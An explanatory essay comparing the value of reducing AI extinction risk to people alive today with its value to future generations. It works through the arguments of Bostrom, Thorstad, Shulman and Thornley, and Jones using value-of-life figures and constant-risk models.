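# High background extinction risk and the value of AI safety to present and future people

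## What are the two ways of valuing a reduction in AI risk?

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, for instance if people built systems far more capable than themselves and then lost control of them. AI safety is the work of making such outcomes less likely. Its value depends partly on facts, such as how large the risk is and how far anyone can reduce it, and partly on who counts. One can count only the benefits to people alive now, or also include everyone who would be born later if humanity survived. Philosophers who include later generations have usually arrived at figures millions of times larger, and many of them conclude that preventing extinction should come before almost any other good cause. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes those figures on mathematical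 rather than moral grounds. He points out that the usual calculations ignore the possibility that a humanity that escapes one catastrophe may soon meet another.

Suppose a government funds a programme that lowers the probability of AI-caused extinction this century from 10% to 9.9%, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. If the roughly 8 billion people alive today have 40 years left on average, extinction now would take 320 billion years of life from them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing that loss saves an expected 320 million life-years, which is equivalent to saving 8 million people who each have 40 years to live.

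The second way also counts the people who would live later. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) supposed that at least a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁸ life-years. A one-in-a-thousand chance of preserving that future is worth 10¹⁵ (a million billion) life-years. That is about three million times the value for present people alone, for the same programme and the same risk.

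### Who counts, and what counts as extinction

The present-person valuation counts only the benefits of a risk reduction to people alive now. The longtermist valuation also counts the benefits to everyone who would live in the future, and gives their lives the same weight as present ones. Bostrom (2026) makes the same distinction in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, between a "person-affecting perspective" based on the interests of existing people and an "impersonal perspective" that includes all possible future generations. Someone who uses the present-person valuation can still take the danger seriously. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on longtermism.

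The longtermist valuation depends on a moral premise. In Bostrom's 2013 paper, the premise is that the value of lives adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it occurs or whether the person already exists. Anyone who thinks that creating a happy person does no good will reject this premise, and with it the larger figure. Thorstad grants a premise of this kind for the sake of argument and disputes Bostrom's arithmetic instead.

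Extinction is also only one of the outcomes that Bostrom classes as existential catastrophes. A civilisation might stagnate for good, or reach its technological limits in some dismal and irreversible form, or reach them in good order and then ruin itself. An AI that took control and left people alive in bad conditions would belong somewhere on that list. To value such cases one has to say how good the remaining life would be, which complicates the models a great deal, and Thorstad leaves them out partly for that reason. With extinction alone in view the sums stay simple, because nothing of value comes afterwards. (Bostrom's "humanity" covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so machines that replaced us could in principle count as survivors. In the case of the government programme, extinction means that no human beings are left.)

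### Units, and the gap ratio

Totals in life-years are large, so a bigger unit is easier to work with. One century-value, or *v*, is the value of a century of human life at today's population, which is 800 billion life-years (8 billion people times 100 years). Living people stand to lose 320 billion life-years, or 0.4*v*, and the programme is worth 0.0004*v* to them.

Bostrom gets the rough figure of 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. The true average is probably higher, because people who have already reached 30 can expect to live somewhat past 73. But the calculation also treats the catastrophe as imminent. If it came thirty years from now, many of today's 8 billion people would already have died of other causes, and the rest would have fewer years to lose. Neither correction matters much in a comparison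 with 10¹⁸.

The gap ratio is the longtermist value of a risk reduction divided by its present-person value. The size of the reduction drops out. If the programme prevents extinction with probability *f*, and the whole human future contains *F* life-years, then

gap ratio = (*f* × *F*) / (*f* × 0.4*v*) = *F* / 0.4*v*.

A programme ten times as effective would be worth ten times as much under both valuations, so the ratio between them would stay the same. The ratio cannot fall below 1 as long as future lives are worth living, because the longtermist valuation includes the people alive now. If humanity were certain to last exactly one more century at its present size, the ratio would be 1/0.4, or 2.5. Any excess over 2.5 comes from a longer future or a larger population.

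| Future assumed, with survival certain throughout | Life-years | Century-values | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's population for 100 years | 8 × 10¹¹ | 1 | 2.5 |
| Today's population for 10,000 years | 8 × 10¹³ | 100 | 250 |
| One billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁸ | 1.25 million | 3.1 million |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10³⁴ | 1.25 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Minds running on computers across the reachable universe | 10⁵⁴ | 1.25 × 10⁴² | 3.1 × 10⁴² |

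### Why the gap is usually thought enormous

The last three rows rest on Bostrom's estimates. He regards the billion-year row as the most conservative of them because it leaves out space settlement and software minds. If a normal life lasts a hundred years, 10¹⁸ life-years make 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by even one millionth of one percentage point is then worth at least 100 million lives (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸). In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses the name "astronomical value thesis" for the general claim that the best options now available for reducing existential risk have astronomical value.

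Bostrom quotes a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see a larger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second prevents all the rest of human history.

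The two valuations differ on this comparison. With 8 billion people alive, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and extinction kills the other 80 million as well. On a present-person valuation, the step from the 99% war to extinction is therefore 99 times smaller than the step from peace to the 99% war. On the longtermist valuation, if the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, the step to extinction loses up to 10¹⁸ life-years, and the first step is trivial by comparison.

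### The assumption that humanity survives

Crediting a programme in this century with 10¹⁸ life-years assumes that humanity, once saved from AI, survives all of the next ten million centuries. The programme does nothing to bring that about. Bostrom himself reports that people who have examined the question typically put total existential risk at 10–20% for this century alone.

Per-century risk, written *r*, is the probability that humanity goes extinct in a given century if it has survived until then. Cumulative risk is the probability that it goes extinct at some point during a longer stretch. If *r* stays the same for *N* centuries,

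cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ.

A risk of 20% per century adds up to a cumulative risk of 67% over five centuries. At 1% per century, the cumulative risk reaches 63% after a hundred centuries. Over spans as long as Bostrom's, even tiny risks make extinction almost certain. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply that defends the longtermist conclusion, gives an example in which a risk of only 0.001% per thousand years leaves humanity with about a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years. The reply accepts this arithmetic and bases its defense on the chance that risk will one day fall to almost zero.

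The programme's 0.1 percentage points are an absolute reduction, which is the original probability minus the new one. A relative reduction is that difference divided by the original probability. Going from 10% to 9.9% is a relative reduction of 1%. If the risk had started at 1%, the same 0.1 points would be a relative reduction of 10%. Bostrom's multiplication only makes sense for absolute reductions, as Thorstad notes, and only for those in cumulative risk.

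The programme acts on this century, raising the probability that humanity reaches 2100 by 0.1 percentage points. It raises the probability that humanity lasts the full billion years by 0.1 percentage points multiplied by the chance of surviving every later century. Bostrom's method in effect sets that chance at 1.

Thorstad works backwards to show how much a seemingly modest cut in cumulative risk requires. Suppose the reduction of 10⁻⁸ applies to cumulative risk over ten million centuries. The chance of surviving the whole period was at least zero before the cut, so it must be at least 10⁻⁸ afterwards. If *r* is the risk per century, (1 − *r*) raised to the power of ten million must therefore be at least 10⁻⁸, which means *r* can be no more than about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad prints 1.6, a slip that doesn't affect the argument.) Someone who starts from a risk of 15–20% per century would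 have to cut it by a factor of about a hundred thousand, and keep it that low for a billion years, to reduce cumulative risk by one millionth of one percentage point.

The government programme does no better. For its 0.1 percentage points to be a cut in cumulative risk, the average risk per century would have to be below seven in ten million, and no testing regime or safety standard adopted this decade could guarantee that. Bostrom's sentence is true if "existential risk" means the total risk over the whole period, so Thorstad seems right to call it misleading rather than false. It can mislead readers into applying a number that holds for cumulative risk to a project that can only affect the next few decades.

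The present-person figure also assumes that people saved from an AI catastrophe won't die in a different one before their 40 years are up, but this assumption has little effect. Even if other catastrophes had a 20% chance per century of killing them, spread evenly over time, the 320 billion life-years would fall by only about 4%. The same risk would build up far more over a billion years than over 40.

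### What could still go wrong

These other dangers are usually called background risk, but not all writers mean the same thing by it. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) use it to mean the risk from natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They infer that the chance of natural extinction is likely below 1 in 87,000 a year, or a little over 0.1% per century, because *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The range that Bostrom reports for all causes together starts at 10%, about a hundred times higher, so counting only natural hazards would leave out nearly all the danger that people worry about.

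Thorstad uses "background risk" for every risk other than the one an intervention targets. In his example of a biosecurity programme, AI is part of the background risk; for an AI programme, engineered pandemics would be. He splits the century's total risk into targeted and background risk, and assumes for simplicity that the two kinds of catastrophe never happen in the same century. Without that assumption, an intervention reduces total risk by slightly less than it reduces the targeted risk. If other causes had an independent 5% chance of ending humanity this century, cutting AI risk by 0.1 percentage points would cut total risk by 0.095 points.

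However, later AI systems can be just as dangerous as other causes of extinction, and preventing an AI catastrophe in 2060 does not by itself prevent one in 2260. For the gap ratio, background risk therefore has to include all the extinction risk, in this century and later ones, that remains regardless of what people do about the risk they are now reducing. In this century that includes pandemics and wars, and in later centuries it also includes AI.

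How much AI adds to extinction risk in later centuries depends on whether it poses a state risk or a transition risk. A state risk lasts as long as some condition lasts, so the total risk grows with time. An asteroid, for example, is more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk comes from moving from one condition to another and ends when the move is complete. According to *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Bostrom appears to have originated the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and AI is perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk. If AI does pose a transition risk, humanity faces the danger from it once, and it adds nothing to the risk after that. But AI could also pose a state risk, for instance if dangerous systems stayed cheap to build and somebody was always free to build one.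 Even if AI poses only a transition risk, other dangers will remain after the transition unless advanced AI helps to remove them. Much will depend on the time of perils hypothesis, the hope that total risk will soon drop to a very low level and stay there.

The future still has value even if humanity fails to last a billion years. Humanity might last five hundred years, or fifty thousand, and every one of those centuries counts in the longtermist valuation. One further century, if it were certain, would give a gap ratio of 2.5, and ten million certain centuries would give a ratio in the millions. If survival is not assumed and each century has its own chance of being the last, the ratio falls somewhere between those two.

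## How much is it worth to the people alive today?

A programme that cuts AI risk from 10% to 9.9% saves living people an expected 320 million life-years. To compare that benefit with the programme's cost, a government needs to express it in money, and US agencies have a standard way of converting risks to life into dollars. Shulman and Thornley and the economist Charles Jones have applied this method to catastrophic risk. All three conclude that the United States should spend far more on reducing the risk than it does, even if future generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley's calculation needs only modest assumptions about how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones's largest figures are too high for the 1% risk he assumes, but much of his argument holds if the risk is several percent.

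### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would save one life on average. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life, or VSL. The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk, so it doesn't mean that a person would accept $10 million to die.

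Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) by asking people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they accept for dangerous jobs and how much they spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with values updated in March 2026, sets the VSL at $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that value, a road-safety rule that saves 100 lives is worth up to $1.42 billion.

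Benefits that arrive later count for less. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a dollar of benefit in ten years is worth 51 cents today, and at 3% it is worth 74 cents. Governments change these rates. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that the Trump administration revoked 2023 guidance that specified a 2% rate and restored the 2003 version, under which agencies use 3% and 7%.

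Agencies can also stop putting a money value on the lives their rules save. The Environmental Protection Agency did this in January 2026 for its rules on fine particles and ozone. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the agency considered past estimates too uncertain. Kip Viscusi, who helped to develop the government's system more than four decades ago, told Newsday that a zero value for lives saved was "unprecedented." The benefits of AI safety are far less certain than those of clean air, so an agency that applied the same standard to AI safety would give it no value.

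### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Nearly all the money goes to pandemic measures. They budget about $176 billion for a decade of the Biden administration's biodefence plans, and $122 billion for a network that would test waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. Nuclear measures and AI safety get up to $10 billion each. The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to "less than $400 billion".

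They assume that the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. By a global catastrophe they mean an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so it need not be extinction. With a world population under 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying in one. The rest is multiplication:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
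| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, after ten years' discounting at 7% | $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans alive in 2025 | 80% × $646 billion | $517 billion |

The 80% comes from population and life-expectancy figures. If the package prevented a catastrophe in 2035, about 80% of the American life-years saved would belong to people already alive in 2025. So the interests of living Americans are enough to justify the package, without counting the other 96% of the world.

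The inputs are deliberately low. Seven million dollars was the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and 7% was the highest discount rate in official use. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is a better estimate, which puts the ratio of benefits to costs above 5. If they also use the department's main figure for 2021, $11.8 million, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits come to $8.05 trillion and the ratio to over 20. (Both ratios count Americans not yet born. If the same 80% applies, the second is about 16 for those already alive.)

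Health economists often judge a treatment by whether it costs less than some threshold per year of healthy life, and by this standard the result is closer. At a threshold of $100,000, the 0.1-point reduction is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, it is worth less than the package costs, although a 0.5-point reduction would still be worth much more.

The answer therefore depends on how much the package reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. The argument for 0.1 points is a thought experiment about a huge set of worlds that differ in whatever we are unsure about. Shulman and Thornley say that in at least one of every thousand of these worlds, the package would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise happen this decade. They estimate the total risk by combining the philosopher Toby Ord's figures for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered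 pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war). This gives 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. A cut of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth of the risk this decade, which seems modest for $400 billion. A cut of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter, which is a lot to expect from a package that spends about 3% of its budget on AI when AI accounts for over half of the risk.

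Experience with COVID-19 also supports the biological measures. The pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another like it by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. AI safety has no comparable record of past disasters, but its share of the budget is so small that it needs to achieve very little. At the rate in the table, the benefit to living Americans would cover $10 billion of spending if that spending lowered the decade's risk by 0.002 percentage points.

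### The case for a policy based on cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley argue from these calculations that people who care about the far future should ask governments to fund every measure against catastrophe that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. They also argue that these people should not ask for more on behalf of future generations than citizens are willing to give.

Part of the argument is about what voters will accept. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have reason to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay out of dangerous fields, or keep people in sealed underground colonies, and cut Social Security and medical care to fund these measures. Such a government would soon lose office, whereas under cost-benefit analysis people pay roughly what safety is worth to them.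 US agencies have had to use cost-benefit analysis for major regulations since the Reagan administration.

The cheaper policy would also achieve almost as much. Many of the best ways to prevent extinction also save a great many lives soon, so they pass the test anyway. Once they are in place, further measures reduce the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point. Early detection that halves the second chance would do the same on its own, but after the first measure it cuts the risk by only a quarter of a point.

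A well-stocked shelter might let a few survivors rebuild, but it would save so few people that refuges are hard to justify by their value to those alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund shelters from what citizens are willing to pay to support moral causes. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. Their claim that little would be lost overall is a judgment about how fast returns diminish, which the pathogen numbers illustrate but don't prove. If the measures that cut AI risk most turned out to be very expensive ones, such as a long delay in development, the two policies would differ more.

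### How much of its income should a selfish society spend?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) looks for the best amount to spend, rather than testing whether a particular package passes a cost-benefit test. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

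His model has one representative person, who cares only about his or her own life. The person has income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing AI risk and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β is a discount factor that makes the future count for somewhat less than the present. Spending should rise until one more dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in survival, which means *u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*)β*V*. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, Jones rearranges this condition as

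*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × β*V* / (*u*′(*c*)*c*).

The three factors on the right are the effectiveness of spending, the size of the risk, and the value of life in units of consumption. Effectiveness, η, is the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%. For a rough lower bound, Jones takes η as 0.01 and the risk as 1%. A value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million is about 180 times yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the three factors gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or 1.8% of income.

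To get exact answers, he has to specify how spending affects risk. He assumes that spending can remove only some of the risk, and that each additional year's worth of GDP spent removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk.

| Input | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
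| Fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| Discount factor per year | 0.99 | fixed |
| Value placed on future generations | none | fixed |

With the baseline inputs, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in total. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and this amount removes two-thirds of that half, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the initial risk lowers the optimum to 8.3% of GDP a year, and doubling it raises the optimum to 23.2%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the optimum is 5.9%.

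Jones then gives future people a little weight by adding one future generation as large as the present population and valuing a newborn's whole life at twice a 40-year-old's remaining life. This is still far from the longtermist valuation, but it raises the optimum to 29.5%.

Because the inputs are so uncertain, he also ran 10 million Monte Carlo simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from their ranges.

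| Simulations | Average share of GDP | Runs where zero is best | Runs where at least 1% is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, risk of 0–2% | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| One future generation added | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Selfish, risk of 0–10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

But a selfish person would turn down the baseline bargain. Giving up 15.8% of $56,000 a year for ten years costs about $88,000 and lowers the risk of dying at the end of the decade by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the person's remaining life at that point at $7.5 million, so the reduction is worth only about $25,000. By Jones's own estimate, a person would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP, or 6% a year for ten years, to remove all of the removable risk.

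The problem seems to be that the equation lets spending build up over ten years but counts only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years divides the benefit side by about ten. With a 1% risk and the other baseline inputs, the best amount to spend is then zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes roughly 2.4%, and the best amount reaches about 8% of GDP at a 5% risk and 15.8% at a 10% risk. Counting one future generation would justify spending about 5% of GDP even at a 1% risk. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are also too high.

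Jones published the paper as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), and the chapter's abstract still recommends spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases considered. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts that 1% at more than $310 billion and repeats the average of about 8%. Spending on that scale is justified on selfish grounds only if the risk is several percent or the spending works better than Jones assumes.

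### Does the money work, and is the risk real?

His assumption about effectiveness is very pessimistic for the first dollars. If US GDP is about $31 trillion, his baseline curve implies that $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that their $400 billion achieves at least 0.1 points, over twenty times as much, though against three risks rather than one. The corrected answer is zero only because his curve is too flat at the start to justify any spending. If a few early projects are cheap and useful, some spending is worthwhile even at a 1% risk.

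Spending on AI safety could also raise the risk, which none of the models allows for. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), a forum post about Jones's paper, observed that people in the field often accuse one another of increasing the danger, and feared that spending $100 billion a year might also increase it.

Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asks in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* what the money would buy. During the pandemic, people knew what they were giving up and which deaths they were trying to prevent. With AI, most proposals for reducing risk also change how fast companies develop the technology, so it is hard to separate safety spending from a decision to build less. Lashkari also notes that all US investment in AI was then about 1% of GDP, which is as much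 as Jones's minimum for safety spending alone.

Lashkari is wary of the risk figures too. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Such answers can shift with the wording, and people handle small probabilities badly. Lashkari also quotes critics who say the survey's questions assumed a doom-laden point of view. But he does not conclude that society should spend less. A planner who distrusts any single estimate might prepare for the worst plausible one, which would favour spending more. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, questions the danger itself. He argues that people will not threaten an AI that is economically valuable to them, so it would have no need to kill them in self-defence. This argument does not address accidents, misuse or other conflicts of interest.

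It is also uncertain whether a VSL drawn from car crashes and risky jobs applies to extinction. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) instead uses what the United States has paid to reduce another threat to everyone, an asteroid strike. She estimates that about $3 billion of spending cut the ten-year chance of an asteroid destroying the US population by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people, that is some 4,000 expected lives saved, at about $0.75 million each. Replacing Jones's comparable figure of $7.5 million with one this low would bring even his original baseline down to zero.

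Chevalier offers several explanations. People may really care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or they may not grasp very small probabilities. Countries can also let others pay, because a deflected asteroid saves everyone whether they paid or not. Only the first explanation would be a reason to use the lower value. Free-riding explains why governments underspend and is a reason for them to share the cost. Shulman and Thornley make the same point about a $1 trillion measure that lowers risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could split the cost and each gain more than it paid.

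Jones ends his paper by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, turns this into a question about computing power. In his model, a laboratory divides its chips between customers, research into stronger models, and safety research, so extra chips for safety must come from one of the other two uses. Taking them from research delays the completion of the laboratory's most advanced model, after which its research chips can go to customers. If customers could use those chips at once, the delay would deprive them of so much that it is better to take chips from customers now. Otherwise, it is better to take them from research. In the main scenario, safety work that deprives customers of about two months' worth of services lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger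 is smaller to begin with. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario built on judgments about risk. His model describes what people give up for safety more concretely than Jones's does, but the size of the benefit is still an assumption.

### Why background risk hardly matters here

Other catastrophes with a combined risk of 20% per century reduce the life-years that living people stand to gain by only about 4%, and they barely change the dollar figures. Jones would include these risks in the discount factor, since a lower chance of being alive in the future has the same effect as caring less about it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) develops the same idea. In its model, extinction risk always makes people more impatient, whereas having children can partly offset the effect of their own mortality. A high risk of extinction therefore weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it.

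A background risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% a year, which lowers Jones's yearly discount factor only from 0.99 to about 0.988. Background risk in the decade before the AI risk arrives reduces the value of being saved by about 2%, and background risk over the 30 years of life afterward reduces it by another 3%. Optimal spending in his original equation falls from 15.8% of GDP to about 15.2%.

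The same background risk would reduce the benefit to living Americans from $517 billion to roughly $485 billion, which is still more than the package costs. Living people receive most of the benefit within a few decades, so even on the lowest assumptions, background risk would have to approach 60% per century before the package's costs exceeded its benefits to them.

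## How much is the future worth if extinction risk stays high?

Background risk barely changes how much living people gain from averting a catastrophe, but it can greatly shorten humanity's expected future. If extinction risk stays at 20% per century, humanity has about one chance in nine of surviving ten centuries and one in five billion of surviving a hundred. A programme that prevents extinction this century then adds a few centuries to the expected future, compared with ten million in Bostrom's calculation.

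Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, described a simple model of this kind, in which the value of reducing the risk is "large, but not overwhelming". Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, worked through the algebra and tested some of the assumptions. (Later writers cite him as Thomas Adamczewski.) Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, used their model to argue that high estimates of extinction risk weaken the longtermist case for reducing it.

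### The constant-risk model

The model assumes that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and that the risk of extinction is the same in every century, *r*. It assigns no value to the century in which humanity goes extinct or to anything afterwards.

At a risk of 20%, this century has an expected value of 0.8*v*. The next has an expected value of 0.64*v*, because humanity must survive both, and the one after that 0.512*v*. Adding up all the centuries gives the expected value of the future:

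*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

We can derive the formula without adding up the endless sum. With probability 1 − *r*, humanity survives this century. It has then gained *v* and faces the same prospects as at the start, which are worth *V*. So *V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*). Multiplying out the right-hand side and cancelling *V* leaves *rV* = (1 − *r*)*v*, and dividing by *r* gives the formula.

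At an extinction risk of 20% per century, the human future is worth 4*v*, or 3.2 trillion life-years. At 1% it is worth 99*v*, and at 0.1% it is worth 999*v*. Bostrom's billion-year future was worth 1.25 million *v*. Thorstad applies the same correction for extinction risk to Bostrom's count of 10¹⁶ future lives, which assumed a billion people at a time. At 20% per century, the expected number of future lives falls to 4 billion, about half the number of people alive today. At 0.1% it is about a trillion.

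Most of this value also comes early. By Sittler's formula, half of it lies within the next 69 centuries if the risk is 1%, and within about three centuries if the risk is 20%. He concludes that unless the risk is extremely low, the long-term future means hundreds of thousands of years, or at most millions.

### What a cut in this century's risk is worth

If humanity survives this century, it gains the value of the century itself, *v*, plus the expected value of the future after it, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. Surviving this century is therefore worth 5*v* if extinction risk is 20% per century and 100*v* if it is 1%.

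An absolute cut of *d* in this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by *d*, so it is worth *dv*/*r*. The government programme that lowers AI risk from 10% to 9.9% has a *d* of 0.001. If the total risk in every later century is 20%, the programme is worth 0.005*v*, or 4 billion life-years. That is 250,000 times less than the 10¹⁵ life-years it seemed to be worth when survival was assumed to be certain. The value of Bostrom's cut of one millionth of one percentage point falls even further. With his population of a billion and later risk at 20%, making that cut this century is worth 50 lives, compared with his estimate of 100 million.

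High background risk lowers the value of an absolute cut in risk because it shortens the future that the cut protects. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19%, or from 2% to 1%, gives humanity one extra chance in a hundred of surviving the century. If the risk stays at 20% in every later century, the survivors can expect four more centuries, and the cut is worth 0.05*v*. If it stays at 2%, they can expect 49, and the cut is worth 0.5*v*.

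Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* lowers it by *f* × *r* in absolute terms. The value of this reduction is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving a constant risk of 20% for one century removes ten percentage points, each worth 0.05*v*. Halving a constant risk of 2% removes only one point, but that point is worth 0.5*v*, so the total value is the same. Even a programme that removed all of this century's risk would add only *v*.

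Whether percentage points or proportional cuts are the better guide depends on how hard it is to reduce a risk that is already low. In a passage that Sittler quotes, Ord argues that a percentage point is worth more when few are left but is also harder to remove, and that there is "no sweet spot between these extremes". He adds that halving the risk might mean giving up new technologies or living with much stronger surveillance, so a gain of half a century is not out of proportion to the effort. That lower risks are harder to reduce is only a rough rule, because a danger that accounts for most of a high risk might be easy to remedy, and a small danger might have no remedy.

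### This century's risk and later risk

The formulas use the same letter for the risk that the programme reduces and the risks that remain afterwards, but Sittler separates them. If the risk is *r*₁ in this century and *r* in each later century, the future is worth (1 − *r*₁)*v*/*r*, and an absolute cut of *d* in *r*₁ is still worth *dv*/*r*. The *r* in the denominator is the later risk, so the value of a one-percentage-point cut in *r*₁ doesn't depend on how dangerous the present century is.

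High risk this century strengthens the case for acting if action cuts that risk by a given proportion. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 1% in every later one. Halving this century's risk removes ten percentage points, each worth *v*, the value of one century, for a total of 10*v*. If the risk stayed at 20% in every later century, the same cut would be worth 0.5*v*.

Thorstad's claim about pessimism applies to people who expect the danger to last. He cites Ord's one in six and a median of 19% from a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk as pessimistic estimates, but both cover only the period up to 2100. Someone can accept either number and still think that the risk will be far lower in 2200. *High risk, low reward* calls this possibility the time of perils hypothesis, and treats it as the best way for a pessimist to keep the astronomical figures.

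### How far the gap narrows

Thorstad does not calculate the gap ratio, but it follows from his formula. An absolute cut of *d* is worth *dv*/*r* to everyone who will ever live. To the people alive today it is worth 0.4*dv*, since they have 0.4*v* to lose. Therefore

gap ratio = (*dv*/*r*) / (0.4*dv*) = 2.5/*r*.

The table applies this to the government programme.

| Risk in each later century | Value of surviving this century | Programme's value to everyone | Programme's value to living people | Gap ratio |
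|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000*v* | 1*v* | 0.0004*v* | 2,500 |
| 1% | 100*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.0004*v* | 250 |
| 20% | 5*v* | 0.005*v* | 0.0004*v* | 12.5 |
| 50% | 2*v* | 0.002*v* | 0.0004*v* | 5 |
| 100% | 1*v* | 0.001*v* | 0.0004*v* | 2.5 |

With survival certain for a billion years, the ratio of the longtermist valuation to the present-person one was about three million. A constant extinction risk of even 0.1% per century, which is lower than almost anyone in this debate estimates for the present, reduces the ratio to 2,500. At 20% per century, it is still more than twelve. A factor of twelve can easily determine whether an expensive project is worth its cost, though estimates of how much any given project reduces the risk differ by well over that factor.

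For relative cuts the ratio is the same. Removing 1% of a constant risk is worth 0.01*v* to everyone, whatever the risk is. Its value to living people rises from 0.00004*v* when the risk is 1% to 0.0008*v* when the risk is 20%, because 1% of a larger risk is a larger reduction. So for relative cuts, the gap narrows because living people have more to gain.

The gap remains even in the bottom row, where extinction in the next century is certain. The ratio there is 2.5 because people born later in this century also count.

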